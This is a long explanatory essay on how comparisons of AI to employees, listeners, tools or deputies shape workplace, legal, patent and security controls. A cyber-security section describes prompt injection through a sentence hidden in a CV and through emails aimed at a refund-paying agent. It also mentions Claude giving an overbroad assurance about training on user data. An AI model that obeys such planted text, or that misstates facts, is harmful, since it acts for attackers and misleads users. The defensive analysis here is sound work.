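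Wiles told HCAMag, in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, that such managers are "just kind of kicking it down the road". They may also have realized that they had reviewed the documents badly. The average manager caught about four errors in ten, so asking for help was usually the right choice. Managers with agents on an organizational chart made the right choice more often when the AI was labeled an employee. The team didn't run the second reviews, so the experiment can't show whether another reader would have caught the errors the first one missed.

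The word "employee" alone doesn't explain the results. When managers had AI agents on their organizational chart but thought that Alex, a human, had written the drafts, they reviewed them no worse than a tool's drafts and did not ask for more help. Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers treat an AI employee neither as a tool nor as a person. Managers seem to give it some of the responsibility they would give a subordinate without checking its work as they would a subordinate's.

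### The label did not change the policies managers wanted

After the review, the team asked managers how much authority an assistant like the one in the experiment should have. When the assistant was described as an AI tool, about 43% favored letting it make at least some decisions without a human. Calling it an AI employee raised that share by 6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Managers with agents on an organizational chart reacted no differently. Describing the assistant as human raised the share by 23 points.

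The managers also chose between hiring more people and spending the same money on the AI system. Almost nine in ten chose the system, whichever label they had seen.

These questions are the closest the experiment came to asking managers to write a policy. Deciding how hard to check a budget for errors takes a manager a few minutes and leaves little record, while a recommendation about decision rights makes people think about what the assistant can do. The experiment gives some reason to think that a metaphor can weaken a control in daily use, but little reason to think it leads managers to choose a different one.

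The AI-employee label did raise the share of managers who felt comfortable managing an AI employee, from 58% to about 69%, but it did not make them want to give the agent more power.

### How much weight the subgroup can bear

In their preliminary draft of March 2026, Wiles and colleagues do not say how many managers had agents on an organizational chart. If the share was 23%, as in the survey, then about 187 of the 813 managers did, or about 62 under each label. The averages in the draft imply nearly the same share. The F1 analysis covers only the 713 managers who submitted documents, so it probably compares groups of about 55.

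Groups this small give imprecise estimates. The draft's standard errors imply a 95% interval for the fall in F1 that runs from almost zero to about 13 points. The draft's charts show narrower 90% intervals, so an effect can look clearly different from zero on the chart when a 95% interval would include zero. The evidence on accountability is weaker still, because the difference between these managers and the others in how much the label shifted responsibility is significant only at the 10% level.

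Preregistration helps less here than it does for the average result. Researchers register a trial so that they can't run many comparisons and then present the most striking one as the original question. Bedard et al. filed the registration on January 6, 2026, three days before the experiment began. The public entry lists the outcomes but does not mention a split by organizational chart, and the detailed analysis plan is not public. The split was not the primary one in the registration, according to Heil (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart: Who Holds the Hot Potato?*, a blog post about a later version of the study. (The draft dates the fieldwork to January 2025, which is almost certainly a typo, since the university's ethics board approved the study in December 2025.)

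There are also reasons to take the result seriously. The managers answered the question about charts before they saw any label, so the label can't have influenced who was in the subgroup. The draft contains 24 tests of whether the AI-employee label worked differently for these managers. Four pass the usual 5% threshold, where chance alone would produce about one. However, F1 and recall are nearly the same measurement, so two of the four count as little more than one.

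Wiles and colleagues argue that the label matters once an organization makes it believable. Employees who see agents on an actual organizational chart may take "AI employee" literally, while others may hear it as marketing. To test this, the researchers also split the managers by daily AI use, industry and company size, and did not find the same pattern.

One result from those splits doesn't fit their explanation well. At companies with 1,000 or fewer employees, the label shifted about 5.5 points of accountability onto the AI system (significant at the 1% level), but at larger companies it shifted almost none. Yet large companies more often put agents on their organizational charts, so managers can evidently shift blame to an AI employee for reasons unrelated to a chart.

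The researchers could not randomly assign companies to put agents on their charts. Managers at companies that had done so were less senior on average and used AI more. Those companies may also have already had looser review habits. The experiment can show that these managers reacted differently to the label, but not that the chart caused the difference.

The descriptions differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. A manager might reasonably check less after six months without trouble. But the human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers didn't check his drafts less carefully, so the time difference probably isn't the whole explanation.

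Three of the four authors work for BCG, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI. Its summary, *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, recommends that companies redesign their workflows, a service consultants sell. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the authors did report the null result, but it is a good reason for a team without that interest to replicate the study. The replication should recruit several hundred managers who already have agents on an organizational chart and preregister them as the main group. Until then, a company with AI employees has reason to test its own reviewers with planted errors, but not to assume that they miss a sixth of the errors they would otherwise catch.

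### How 7 points became 16%, 17% and 18%

The 16% drop in the March draft is a fall of 0.069 in the F1 score from a starting value of 0.44. Wiles and colleagues call this a drop in "error catching", but F1 also depends on the number of false alarms. The share of errors that the managers caught fell by about 7 percentage points from 37%, a drop of about 19%.

Heil gives 17%, from the later working paper. The figure is 18% in both BCG's summary of a *Harvard Business Review* article by Kropp, Bedard, Hsu and Lisa Krayer and O'Donnell's *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (2026). The gap between 16% and 18% probably comes from different versions of the analysis or different measures of error detection. It matters little compared with the uncertainty in the estimate.

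A more serious problem is that the 18% comes from a subgroup, while the average effect was close to zero. O'Donnell writes that "people caught 18% fewer errors" when the work came from an AI employee, and BCG's summary attributes the finding to a study of more than 1,200 managers. Neither mentions the subgroup or the average effect, so a manager who read only these accounts would think that calling a chatbot an employee makes the typical reviewer less careful. HCAMag, Krass and Heil all report that the label made little difference to most managers.

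Krass makes a different mistake by listing damage to trust and professional identity among the experiment's results. In the March draft, this evidence comes from the survey, where managers whose leaders call AI a teammate had less trust in how the company would use it and worried more about their jobs. Those managers may work at companies that are planning to replace people. In the experiment, where the team assigned the label at random, worry about job security did not change significantly.

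BCG's headline is also stronger than its own researcher's advice. Kropp told Fortune that the team was not telling companies to keep AI off their charts or to stop naming it. He wants companies that list or name AI to know that doing so changes how people behave.

### The case for the employee comparison

The employee metaphor suggests some controls that the other metaphors leave out. Employers decide which rooms a new employee may enter and which records they may see. PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight* reports that OpenAI's Frontier, a product for supervising agents, gives each agent its own identity and permissions, much as personnel systems do for staff.

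Giving each agent a separate identity, with its own login, lets a company find the agent responsible for a problem and stop it while the others keep running. If five agents share one login and a customer's file disappears, the log shows only that one of the five deleted it, and the company may have to shut them all down to be safe.

Companies have long delegated work to people they can't watch all day. Spinellis, in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, compares delegating to an AI agent with delegating to human workers. As a precaution, companies often divide a job so that no one person can both add a supplier to the accounts and pay it. A firm could divide the same job between two agents. The protection would be weaker if both agents ran on the same model, since a fake invoice that got past one would probably get past the other. Giving one of the two steps to a person or a different kind of program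 would be better.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies the principal-agent problem from economics to AI agents. The problem arises when someone hires a person who has their own goals and whose work is hard to observe. Most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they may pursue a task in ways their users didn't want, so a company still needs the kinds of limits and inspections it uses for staff.

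The comparison can also help a company decide what to test. *CoworkerBench* (2026) scores agents both on doing a task correctly and on behaving as a colleague should, for example by keeping people informed and respecting who is in charge of what. Eleven agents passed 95% of the technical checks and 74% of most organizational ones, but only 57% of the checks on discretion and fairness. A company that thinks of an agent as a tool might run only the technical tests and conclude that the agent is nearly ready to work unsupervised.

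Human professionals who did the same tasks passed 69% of the technical checks, 53% of the organizational ones and 56% of those on discretion and fairness. They worked on an artificially fast clock, so these scores probably understate how well they do at their own jobs. Still, the best agent passed 80% of the discretion and fairness checks, so the results don't support the assumption that a human in the same job would naturally be more discreet. A company choosing an agent for its personnel department should look at the discretion and fairness score before the technical one.

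Wiles and colleagues recommend controls that fit either metaphor. Every agent would have a human owner who answers for its work, important decisions would have minimum standards of review, and managers could not substitute a second review for their own. The experiment included none of these controls. The managers who reviewed ALEX-3's drafts had already read that it reported to them, but those with agents on an organizational chart still assigned themselves less of the responsibility. Naming a supervisor may therefore do little unless the supervisor also knows what to check and what will happen if an error gets through.

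The owner also needs power over the agent. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes workers who remain accountable for outcomes after some or all of the authority to decide has passed to an AI system. Suppose a hospital makes a ward manager the owner of an agent that schedules nurses, but only the technology department can change its settings. If the agent leaves a night shift short of staff, the hospital can hold the manager responsible, but she could not have prevented the shortage. She would need the power to overrule a schedule and switch the agent off, and enough time to read the schedules before they take effect.

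## The listener that remembers: rules on confidential information

BNY limits what each digital employee can see, as a bank would with a new hire. Rules on confidential information more often treat a chatbot as a listener that remembers what people say and may repeat it to strangers.

The clearest example is the October 2025 guidance from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, which told judges in England and Wales that public chatbots "remember every question that you ask them" and can use the information to answer other people. Judges may therefore enter only information that is already public, and should treat whatever they enter as "published to all the world". This is grade 2 evidence because the guidance gives the chatbot's memory as the reason for the restriction.

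The ban is easier to defend than the claim that a chatbot remembers every question. In the same guidance, the judiciary advises judges to turn off the chat history where they can, since this should keep their input out of training and lead to its deletion after 30 days. This setting would not exist if the chatbot remembered every question. But the judiciary wants judges to assume disclosure even with the history off, so the ban would stand without the claim about memory. Boston gave its staff similar advice in 2023 without making that claim.

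In Opinion 512, the ABA warned that "self-learning" tools, which learn from what lawyers type, "by their very nature" risk revealing one client's information improperly, even if only lawyers at a single firm use them (quoted in Zuva's *ABA Formal Opinion 512*). The ABA therefore requires lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering information about the case into such a tool, as Katten's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* explains.

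The D.C. Bar's *Ethics Opinion 388* tells lawyers to ask whether the supplier or other strangers will see the client information they enter, and whether it could appear in answers to later users. A paid product or better contract terms may keep strangers from seeing it. But lawyers must keep the information out of the product unless they are reasonably satisfied that later users won't get it. Removing the client's name may not be enough, because someone could match the prompt to a public court docket. Leaking a secret manufacturing process could harm the client even if nobody knew whose it was.

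All three bodies describe a program that learns from its users, but they chose different controls. The English judiciary bans confidential input, the ABA asks for consent, and the D.C. Bar tells lawyers to find a safer product. Three months before the ABA's opinion, the D.C. Bar wrote that lawyers typically should not even ask clients to consent to wide-ranging disclosures. The controls differ partly because judges, unlike lawyers, have no clients who could consent.

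### Four ways a secret could get out

"Remember" can refer to storage, training, memorization or a memory feature, and each exposes a secret to different people.

Storage means that the provider keeps a copy of the prompt on its servers. The copy doesn't change the model, and other users can't get it by asking the chatbot, but the provider's staff, a hacker or a court might read it. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (Owen, 2026) reports that a California judge ordered the release of an 18-year-old killer's stored chat logs in lawsuits against OpenAI, which had fought to keep them secret.

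The provider may also use stored conversations to train a later model. Staff or contractors who prepare the training data may then read some of them. Training takes time, so a secret won't normally reach a stranger this way by the next day. The D.C. Bar seems to have imagined a more automatic process, suggesting that ChatGPT might have added the invented cases in *Mata* to its dataset because the conversation had gone well. A conversation doesn't change the model's weights by itself, so the company would have had to include it in later training.

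Memorization means that a model can reproduce part of its training text, sometimes word for word. This is the closest match to the fear that a chatbot will repeat to strangers what users typed. It is most likely for text that appears many times, which is why models give the correct date for Einstein's birthday but give false ones for Kalai's. A secret typed once is therefore less likely to be reproduced. But models sometimes reproduce rare passages, and a lawyer who pastes the same contract into 40 prompts may put 40 copies into the training data. A competitor who got a secret manufacturing process from a chatbot couldn't tell from the answer whether it was real, but could test it.

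A memory feature saves notes about a user and adds them to that user's later prompts. It doesn't send the notes to strangers, but if the user is a lawyer, details of one client's divorce might turn up in a letter drafted for another client. The ABA's warning about a tool that only one firm uses applies well to this feature, although the ABA attributed the risk to self-learning.

| Route | Who might see the secret | What reduces the risk |
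|---|---|---|
| Storage | The provider's staff, hackers, courts and investigators | Early deletion, or an agreement to store nothing |
| Training | People who prepare the training data | An opt-out setting or a contract that forbids training |
| Memorization | Users of a later model | The same limits on training |
| Memory feature | People who share the account, or who read text drafted for another client | Turning the feature off, or a separate workspace for each client |

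The English judiciary's sentence about remembering every question conflates these routes. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025) repeated the sentence, then added a correction prompted by an expert and written by Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Claude stated that the major chatbots do not, by default, train on conversations or use them to answer other people. According to the post, the only apparent way to check this was to ask another chatbot.

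Reading the providers' terms, as Judge Jed Rakoff did in *United States v. Heppner* (2026), would have been a better check. By his account, Anthropic told users in its February 2025 privacy policy that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training, and might disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Claude was right that one person's chat doesn't directly enter another person's answers, but its assurance about training was too broad.

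The terms depend on the product and the plan, and they change. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell wrote in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* that widely available systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini collect user data for training and other purposes. She thought business accounts might offer stronger protection, though at a price few individuals would pay. The D.C. Bar mentions "zero data retention", under which the provider keeps neither the prompts nor the answers. This removes most of the risk, because a provider can't later train on a conversation or give it to a court if it hasn't kept it. A promise not to train on conversations is weaker, because the provider still has a copy.

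### Client data in the cloud

The North Carolina State Bar instead considers giving a client's documents to an outside company's AI program "akin to" giving them to other outside software, such as cloud storage. Lawyers already do this, and the State Bar explained how in 2011. Lawyers don't need an infallibly secure product, but they must choose the supplier with reasonable care.

The lawyer looks into the company's experience, reputation and stability. The terms of service should cover how the company protects confidential information and how the lawyer can get it back, or have it destroyed, if the company closes or the contract ends. The lawyer also asks whether the company keeps the information or claims rights over it, a question the State Bar adopted from a draft of the Florida Bar's opinion. The lawyer must keep checking after buying the product and stop using it if new discoveries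 suggest it is unsafe.

The cloud comparison also leads the State Bar to doubt that running a program on a firm's own servers is enough to keep information safe. It says that a small firm may protect its servers less well than a large supplier would, and that some customized programs may still send information back to the original developer.

Suppose Dana Reid's lawyer wants to use AI and a spreadsheet of Reid's monthly sales to work out how much the bakery lost when its oven failed. If she followed the English judges' rule, she would keep the spreadsheet out of any public chatbot, whatever its settings. If she saw the program as what the ABA calls a self-learning tool, she would ask Reid first. If she thought of it as cloud storage, she would read the supplier's contract and upload the file if the contract was good enough.

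The cloud comparison leaves out training, because people don't expect a storage company to build a new product from their files. The State Bar therefore had to warn separately that some public AI programs retain what users enter and train on it. It said lawyers should generally avoid putting client-specific information into them. Its opinion uses both metaphors, treating products a lawyer has vetted as cloud storage and public chatbots as the listener. The ABA also combines them. LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024) reports that the ABA tells lawyers to read a tool's terms of use and privacy policy, and to consult security experts if necessary.

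### Different rules for the same kind of document

In US lawsuits, each side often has to give the other confidential documents, and a protective order limits what the recipient may do with them. Courts treat similar documents differently in these orders.

According to the law firm Fredrikson, a federal court in Minnesota barred the parties in *Fiorito v. Metropolitan Council* (2025) from uploading confidential data to generative AI platforms. The court made no exception for business products whose contracts forbid training and disclosure. In *Morgan*, by contrast, Dominguez Braswell allowed the parties to use a product if its contract forbids the provider to store or use the input to train its model, or to disclose it to third parties except as needed to run the service. The contract must also require the provider to delete the documents on request, and the party using the product must keep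 written proof of these terms.

Archie Morgan, who was representing himself in a discrimination suit against his former employer, had proposed requiring a "secure, closed-circuit environment". Dominguez Braswell thought this mainly addressed break-ins, a familiar risk of cloud storage, rather than the distinct risks of AI platforms. Her clause includes the supplier checks that the cloud comparison suggests, but also covers the risk that the listener metaphor suggests, which is that a model will be trained on confidential information.

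She admitted that the clause would keep the parties from using most free or cheap AI products on confidential documents, which would hurt people without lawyers most. A big firm can buy an account that meets the conditions, but Morgan probably couldn't. In her summary for him, she told him not to put confidential information into "any mainstream AI tool like standard ChatGPT". This is easier to follow than the clause, but it doesn't tell him what to look for in a better contract, and it will go out of date if the products' terms change. Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* recommends that parties base such restrictions on concrete safeguards instead of naming particular tools.

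Not every court is becoming more permissive. In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, a Kansas case decided five days before *Morgan*, the court extended its AI restrictions to documents that weren't even confidential, Boehning and Toal report. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* reports that the parties may not upload any documents they receive from each other to public AI tools.

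A Michigan case makes it hard to attribute these differences to the metaphor. In October 2025, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti ordered the parties in *Warner v. Gilbarco* not to upload confidential documents "onto any AI platform", as Berman (2025) reports in *Order Prohibiting Upload of Confidential Discovery Documents to Artificial Intelligence (“AI”)*. That looks like a rule for a listener who might repeat what it hears, but less than four months later, in the same case, Patti called ChatGPT a tool and not a person. The two rulings are consistent because the ban protected the other side's documents, while the later ruling protected the plaintiff's own preparation for the lawsuit.

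### A third party in New York, a tool in Michigan

On February 10, 2026, Judges Patti and Rakoff issued opposite rulings on whether a person in a legal case could keep their exchanges with a chatbot from the other side.

Two legal protections were at stake. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. The work product doctrine covers material prepared for a lawsuit or trial.

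Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, an executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself, though his lawyers hadn't told him to. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges when they searched his home, so prosecutors did not need Claude's memory or Anthropic's records to obtain the exchanges.

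Rakoff held that neither protection applied. He thought the claim of privilege failed simply because Claude is not a lawyer. He also found that the exchanges were not confidential under Anthropic's privacy policy, and that Heppner had not used Claude to get legal advice from a lawyer. Some commentators had compared typing into Claude to using a cloud word processor. Rakoff answered that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either, and that privilege requires "a trusting human relationship".

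Rakoff's view of Claude as a third party mattered most to the narrower question of whether Heppner's reports should be treated like notes that a client writes for his lawyer, which can be privileged. Rakoff rejected the comparison because Heppner had "first shared the equivalent of his notes with a third-party, Claude". Heppner also lost protection for anything his lawyers had told him that he typed into Claude.

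But Rakoff allowed that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have worked like a professional acting as a lawyer's agent, and privilege can cover such an agent's help. As in North Carolina's rule on consent, the same program can fall into different categories depending on how people use it.

Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer without a lawyer, and the company demanded everything about her use of AI in the case. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.*, Patti (2026) refused because the company had asked too late and the material was protected work product of little or no relevance. Warner had not given up that protection by using ChatGPT, because a person loses it only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands. Patti added that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons", even if people run them in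 the background. Warner had already called ChatGPT a "drafting tool" in her objection, according to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*.

| | *Heppner* | *Warner* |
|---|---|---|
| Type of case | Criminal | Civil |
| Lawyer | Had lawyers, but used Claude on his own | Represented herself |
| Protection the judge ruled on | Privilege and work product | Work product |
| View of the chatbot | Third party | Tool |
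| Provider's terms | Rakoff relied on Anthropic's policy | Patti did not examine OpenAI's terms |
| Result | No protection | Protection |

Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* advises that whether a court sees AI as a tool or a third party may significantly affect its ruling. In these two cases, that distinction mattered less than the contrast suggests. Warner would have kept her protection even if ChatGPT were a third party, because it was not her adversary. Heppner's work-product claim would have failed even if Claude were a tool, because Rakoff held that the doctrine protects lawyers' thinking and no lawyer had asked for the reports. Patti applied a civil rule that also covers what a party prepares personally.

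*Morgan* supports this reading. Dominguez Braswell accepted that using AI "technically discloses information to a third party", but she gave Morgan's work some protection because his opponent was very unlikely to get it without a court order. He still had to name any AI product into which he had put confidential documents. She distinguished *Heppner* on two grounds that don't depend on what a chatbot is like: it was a criminal case, and Heppner had acted independently of his lawyers, while Morgan represented himself.

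She did use a comparison to decide whether Morgan could expect privacy. She pointed out that Google has access to millions of people's messages, yet nobody concludes that Gmail users have given up all confidentiality. She thought chatbot users arguably had an even stronger case for privacy, because chatbots simulate empathy and invite people to confide in them. Rakoff had counted the lack of a human relationship against Heppner. Treating a chatbot as a listener can therefore support either more legal protection or less.

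Commentators on *Heppner* have added their own comparisons. *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) criticizes the ruling by asking whether a defendant who used an AI translator would keep the privilege. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling by likening the program to a conversation partner, and Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* likens Heppner's chats to a Google search. The translator comparison is a good objection to any rule that typing into an AI product always destroys confidentiality. It fits Heppner less well, because a translator conveys what a client wants to tell a lawyer, while Heppner used Claude to develop a defense before he involved his lawyers. Each comparison supports the result its author favors, which is a reason to look at the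 legal rule before the metaphor.

### When an agent opens the files itself

If a chatbot is a listener, a secret should be safe until somebody tells the chatbot. Alan Tillman relied on a similar idea in a trademark lawsuit that Airbnb brought against him in Kansas. He had no lawyer and used ChatGPT to help draft "pretty much every document". The protective order required him to certify certain safeguards in writing before he submitted Airbnb's confidential files to an AI tool. He never certified them, but he let Codex, an OpenAI agent on his computer, open the folder that held the files. "Nothing has been uploaded," he testified, because the files were still on his own hard drive.

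On December 2, 2026, Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving an AI agent access to files counted as submitting them, as Robinson (2026) reports in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*. This makes technical sense because an agent working on a file reads it and adds some or all of its text to the model's input. If the model runs on the provider's servers, that text goes there, even though the file stays where it was.

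Tillman also admitted that he could delete his own folder but could not "independently certify" what happened to copies in the provider's storage and backups. The order had required him to promise something that only the provider could ensure. *Morgan*'s clause is better here because it requires the provider to be bound by contract.

Wieland barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to move the files where his AI tools couldn't access them, but she refused to ban AI from the whole case. Comparing AI to an employee suggests this kind of limit on access, while comparing it to a listener doesn't. The English judiciary's guidance similarly tells judges to refuse AI apps' requests for access to information on their devices. A firm that forbids its staff to "upload" client files should also decide which folders an agent may open.

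## Authorities that changed their comparison: patents, cyber security and evidence

Boston changed its comparison from autocorrect to a calculator but kept the same rule on responsibility. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), by contrast, called AI a tool in both 2024 and 2025 but changed its test for who counts as an inventor. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants his profession to stop comparing an attack on language models to an older flaw in databases. A committee of the US federal courts has kept its comparison with expert witnesses while rewriting the rule that depends on it.

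### Two tests for inventors

A US patent must name the people who invented what it covers. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that only a human being can be an inventor, but it did not decide whether people who invent things with AI's help can get a patent.

The office answered in February 2024, in the USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024). They can, if they contributed significantly. To decide what was significant, the office borrowed the factors from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 case about joint inventors. Each person must:

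- contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or, in some cases, to making it work,
- contribute something that is not insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention, and
- do more than explain well-known ideas to the real inventors.

Courts normally apply these factors to two or more people. The USPTO reasoned that one person working with an AI system had to satisfy them too.

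In November 2025 the USPTO withdrew that approach. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) reserves the *Pannu* factors for inventions with more than one human contributor, because an AI system is not a person and can't be a joint inventor. Someone who works alone with AI need only have conceived the invention, which means having a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The office now considers AI systems "analogous to laboratory equipment, computer software, research databases" and other tools.

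The new comparison is a smaller change than it looks. In 2024 the USPTO had already written that an AI system, "like other tools", may do things that would count as inventing if a human did them. Although the USPTO never called AI a co-inventor, its test treated the model somewhat like one, because the human had to contribute enough alongside what the model supplied.

### One pump seal under both tests

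Suppose Laura Chen, an engineer at a company that makes garden pumps, asks a language model for a seal that keeps sand out of the motor. The model proposes a seal with a spiral groove that pushes sand outward as the shaft turns. Chen has a prototype built, and it works until the groove clogs. She makes the groove deeper toward the outside, which stops the clogging. The company applies for a patent with two claims, the numbered statements that define what it covers. Claim 1 covers any such seal with a spiral groove, and claim 2 covers only those whose groove gets deeper toward the outside.

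Under the 2024 guidance, an examiner would apply the test to each claim separately. Claim 2 would probably pass, because Chen improved the model's design. Claim 1 would probably fail, because the USPTO said that posing a problem is not conception, that recognizing a good answer does not necessarily make someone an inventor, and that just building the invention is not enough. Claim 1 might pass if Chen had written her prompt to draw out this particular solution, for example by asking for shapes that use the shaft's rotation to move sand. Otherwise the company would have to cancel or narrow claim 1, and competitors could sell seals with a plain spiral groove.

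Claim 1 has a better chance under the 2025 guidance. Chen could describe every part of the seal before anyone built the prototype, and the USPTO accepts that AI systems may "generate ideas" and still be tools. But the office defines conception as the formation of the idea in the inventor's mind, and does not explain whether Chen forms an idea by reading and understanding a finished design. In 2024 it cited a court decision holding that taking another's invention and appreciating it is not conception. Chen's lawyers could reply that a language model is not "another" inventor, and a court may eventually have to decide.

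Laboratory equipment is a poor comparison here, because the model proposed the spiral groove and a microscope can't propose a design. The USPTO seems to have needed a second comparison, to human helpers, to cover this. It cited older decisions that let inventors use "the services, ideas, and aid of others", including conversations with scientists. But if a colleague had proposed the groove to Chen, the company would probably have to name that colleague as a joint inventor, whereas it names only Chen when the proposal comes from the model.

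The two tests would lead the company to keep different records:

| | 2024 test | 2025 test |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must be able to show | Chen contributed significantly to each claim | Chen had a complete and definite idea of the invention |
| Most useful record | Prompts and outputs, with a note of what Chen added to each claim | A dated description by Chen that covers every element of each claim |
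| Use of the prototype tests | They show what she changed after the groove clogged | They help show when her idea was complete |
| Record that could hurt | A chat log in which the model supplies all of claim 1 | Notes in which she can't yet say how the seal works |

The chat log mattered more in 2024 because applicants had to disclose evidence that an AI system had made a contribution credited to a named inventor. The USPTO also suggested that patent lawyers ask whether and how their clients had used AI. Still, it expected that applicants would rarely submit information about inventorship. Under both documents, examiners initially presume that the application names the right inventors. The records would matter most if a competitor challenged the patent in court.

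Chen's company should still keep her prompts. The USPTO noted in 2024 that its guidance does not have the force of law, so a court hearing a challenge in ten years will apply the case law and need not follow either version of the guidance. The law firm Morgan Lewis still advises companies to document the human contribution (*USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, 2025).

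### A new administration as the rival explanation

President Biden ordered the first document in October 2023 and gave the office 120 days to produce it. The second carries out a January 2025 order in which President Trump told agencies to revise the previous administration's policies to promote American leadership in AI, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Issues New AI Inventorship Guidance, Snubs Vidal’s Approach* (2025).

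The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) attribute the revision to the "change of administrations" and not to any change in the law. They compare it to sports officials being told to focus on different things under the same rules. Every court decision that the USPTO cited in 2025 is older than the 2024 guidance, which supports their account. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, call the revision "a significant policy shift". Both descriptions are fair, because the courts' law is the same but the examiner now asks someone in Chen's position a different question.

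This is weak grade 3 evidence that comparisons shape controls. The comparison and the test changed together, but so did the office's director and the policy he was carrying out. If the office wanted to grant more patents, it had a reason to compare AI to laboratory equipment, and in that case the policy led to the metaphor. The USPTO also called AI a tool in both years, so that word can't have determined the test. In 2024 the office took it to mean that the human must supply enough of the invention, and in 2025 that the tool's share doesn't count against the human.

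### Cyber security: from a fixable flaw to a confusable deputy

Suppose an employer has a language model sort job applications. The model receives the employer's instructions and the applications as one run of text, so it may follow a sentence an applicant has hidden in a CV as if it were an instruction. Security specialists call this prompt injection, after SQL injection, in which a website's database runs a visitor's text as a command.

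Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. In the NCSC's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, explains that a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can label outside text as data and train the model to prioritize real instructions. These measures make attacks harder, but they don't create a firm boundary between data and instructions.

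David C calls the comparison with SQL injection "dangerous" because people who remember that flaw expect a similar fix. He would rather they think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model will stay confusable.

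The choice of comparison affects where an organization puts its effort. Suppose an insurer has an AI agent that reads customers' emails and can pay refunds. A manager who expects a cure might buy a filter that catches 99% of malicious emails and consider the problem solved. If each malicious email has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 500 has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993). The filter also doesn't limit how much the agent then pays out.

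A manager who thinks of the agent as a confusable deputy would start with the payments. An ordinary program, without a language model, could cap each refund and hold anything larger for a member of staff. David C recommends putting more effort into safeguards of this kind than into keeping malicious text away from the model. He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from someone should have no more power than that person has. Under this rule, the insurer's agent could change a customer's address after confirming who the customer is, because customers can do that themselves, but it could not approve a refund, which customers can't do.

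That rule would help a bank like BNY decide which emailed requests its agents may carry out. It also departs from the employee comparison, since an employee keeps her authority when she opens a letter from a stranger. Her employer also trusts her more after a year without mistakes. Such a year is weaker evidence that the insurer's agent is reliable, because it may only mean that nobody has tried to trick the agent yet.

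The remaining controls are also based on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. Organizations should log what the model reads and does, and investigate failed attempts to use its tools, because attackers often need several tries. They should distrust any product marketed as stopping prompt injection altogether. If the risk that remains is too high for a system, a language model may be the wrong choice for it.

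David C is less consistent about whether prompt injection can be fixed. He writes in one place that it "may never" be fully mitigated and in another that the risk can't be mitigated. Limits on an agent's powers are useful either way, and an organization can loosen them if researchers find a fix.

This is grade 2 evidence, because David C argues from the comparison to the controls. His argument would hold without the deputy comparison, though, since the missing boundary between instructions and data is reason enough to limit what a model can do. The NCSC also did not replace a comparison of its own. David C attributes the comparison he rejects to other security professionals, so there is no earlier NCSC rule to compare with the new advice.

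He still compares prompt injection to SQL injection to warn about delay, which is a reasonable use of the comparison even though it is a poor guide to the remedy. Many companies built websites on databases before they protected them, and a decade of break-ins and leaks followed. He expects something similar if companies add language models to most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

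### Evidence: the machine as expert witness

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side that calls an expert witness to show the judge that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods that the expert applied reliably. If an expert relies on an AI program, the judge examines the program as part of this test.

The difficulty arises when nobody calls an expert. A police officer might testify that a facial recognition program matched the defendant to a picture from a shop's camera, without knowing how the program works. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, says that Rule 702 does not clearly apply to such an officer. In an abstract quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no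 evidence rule squarely stops a victim or an officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

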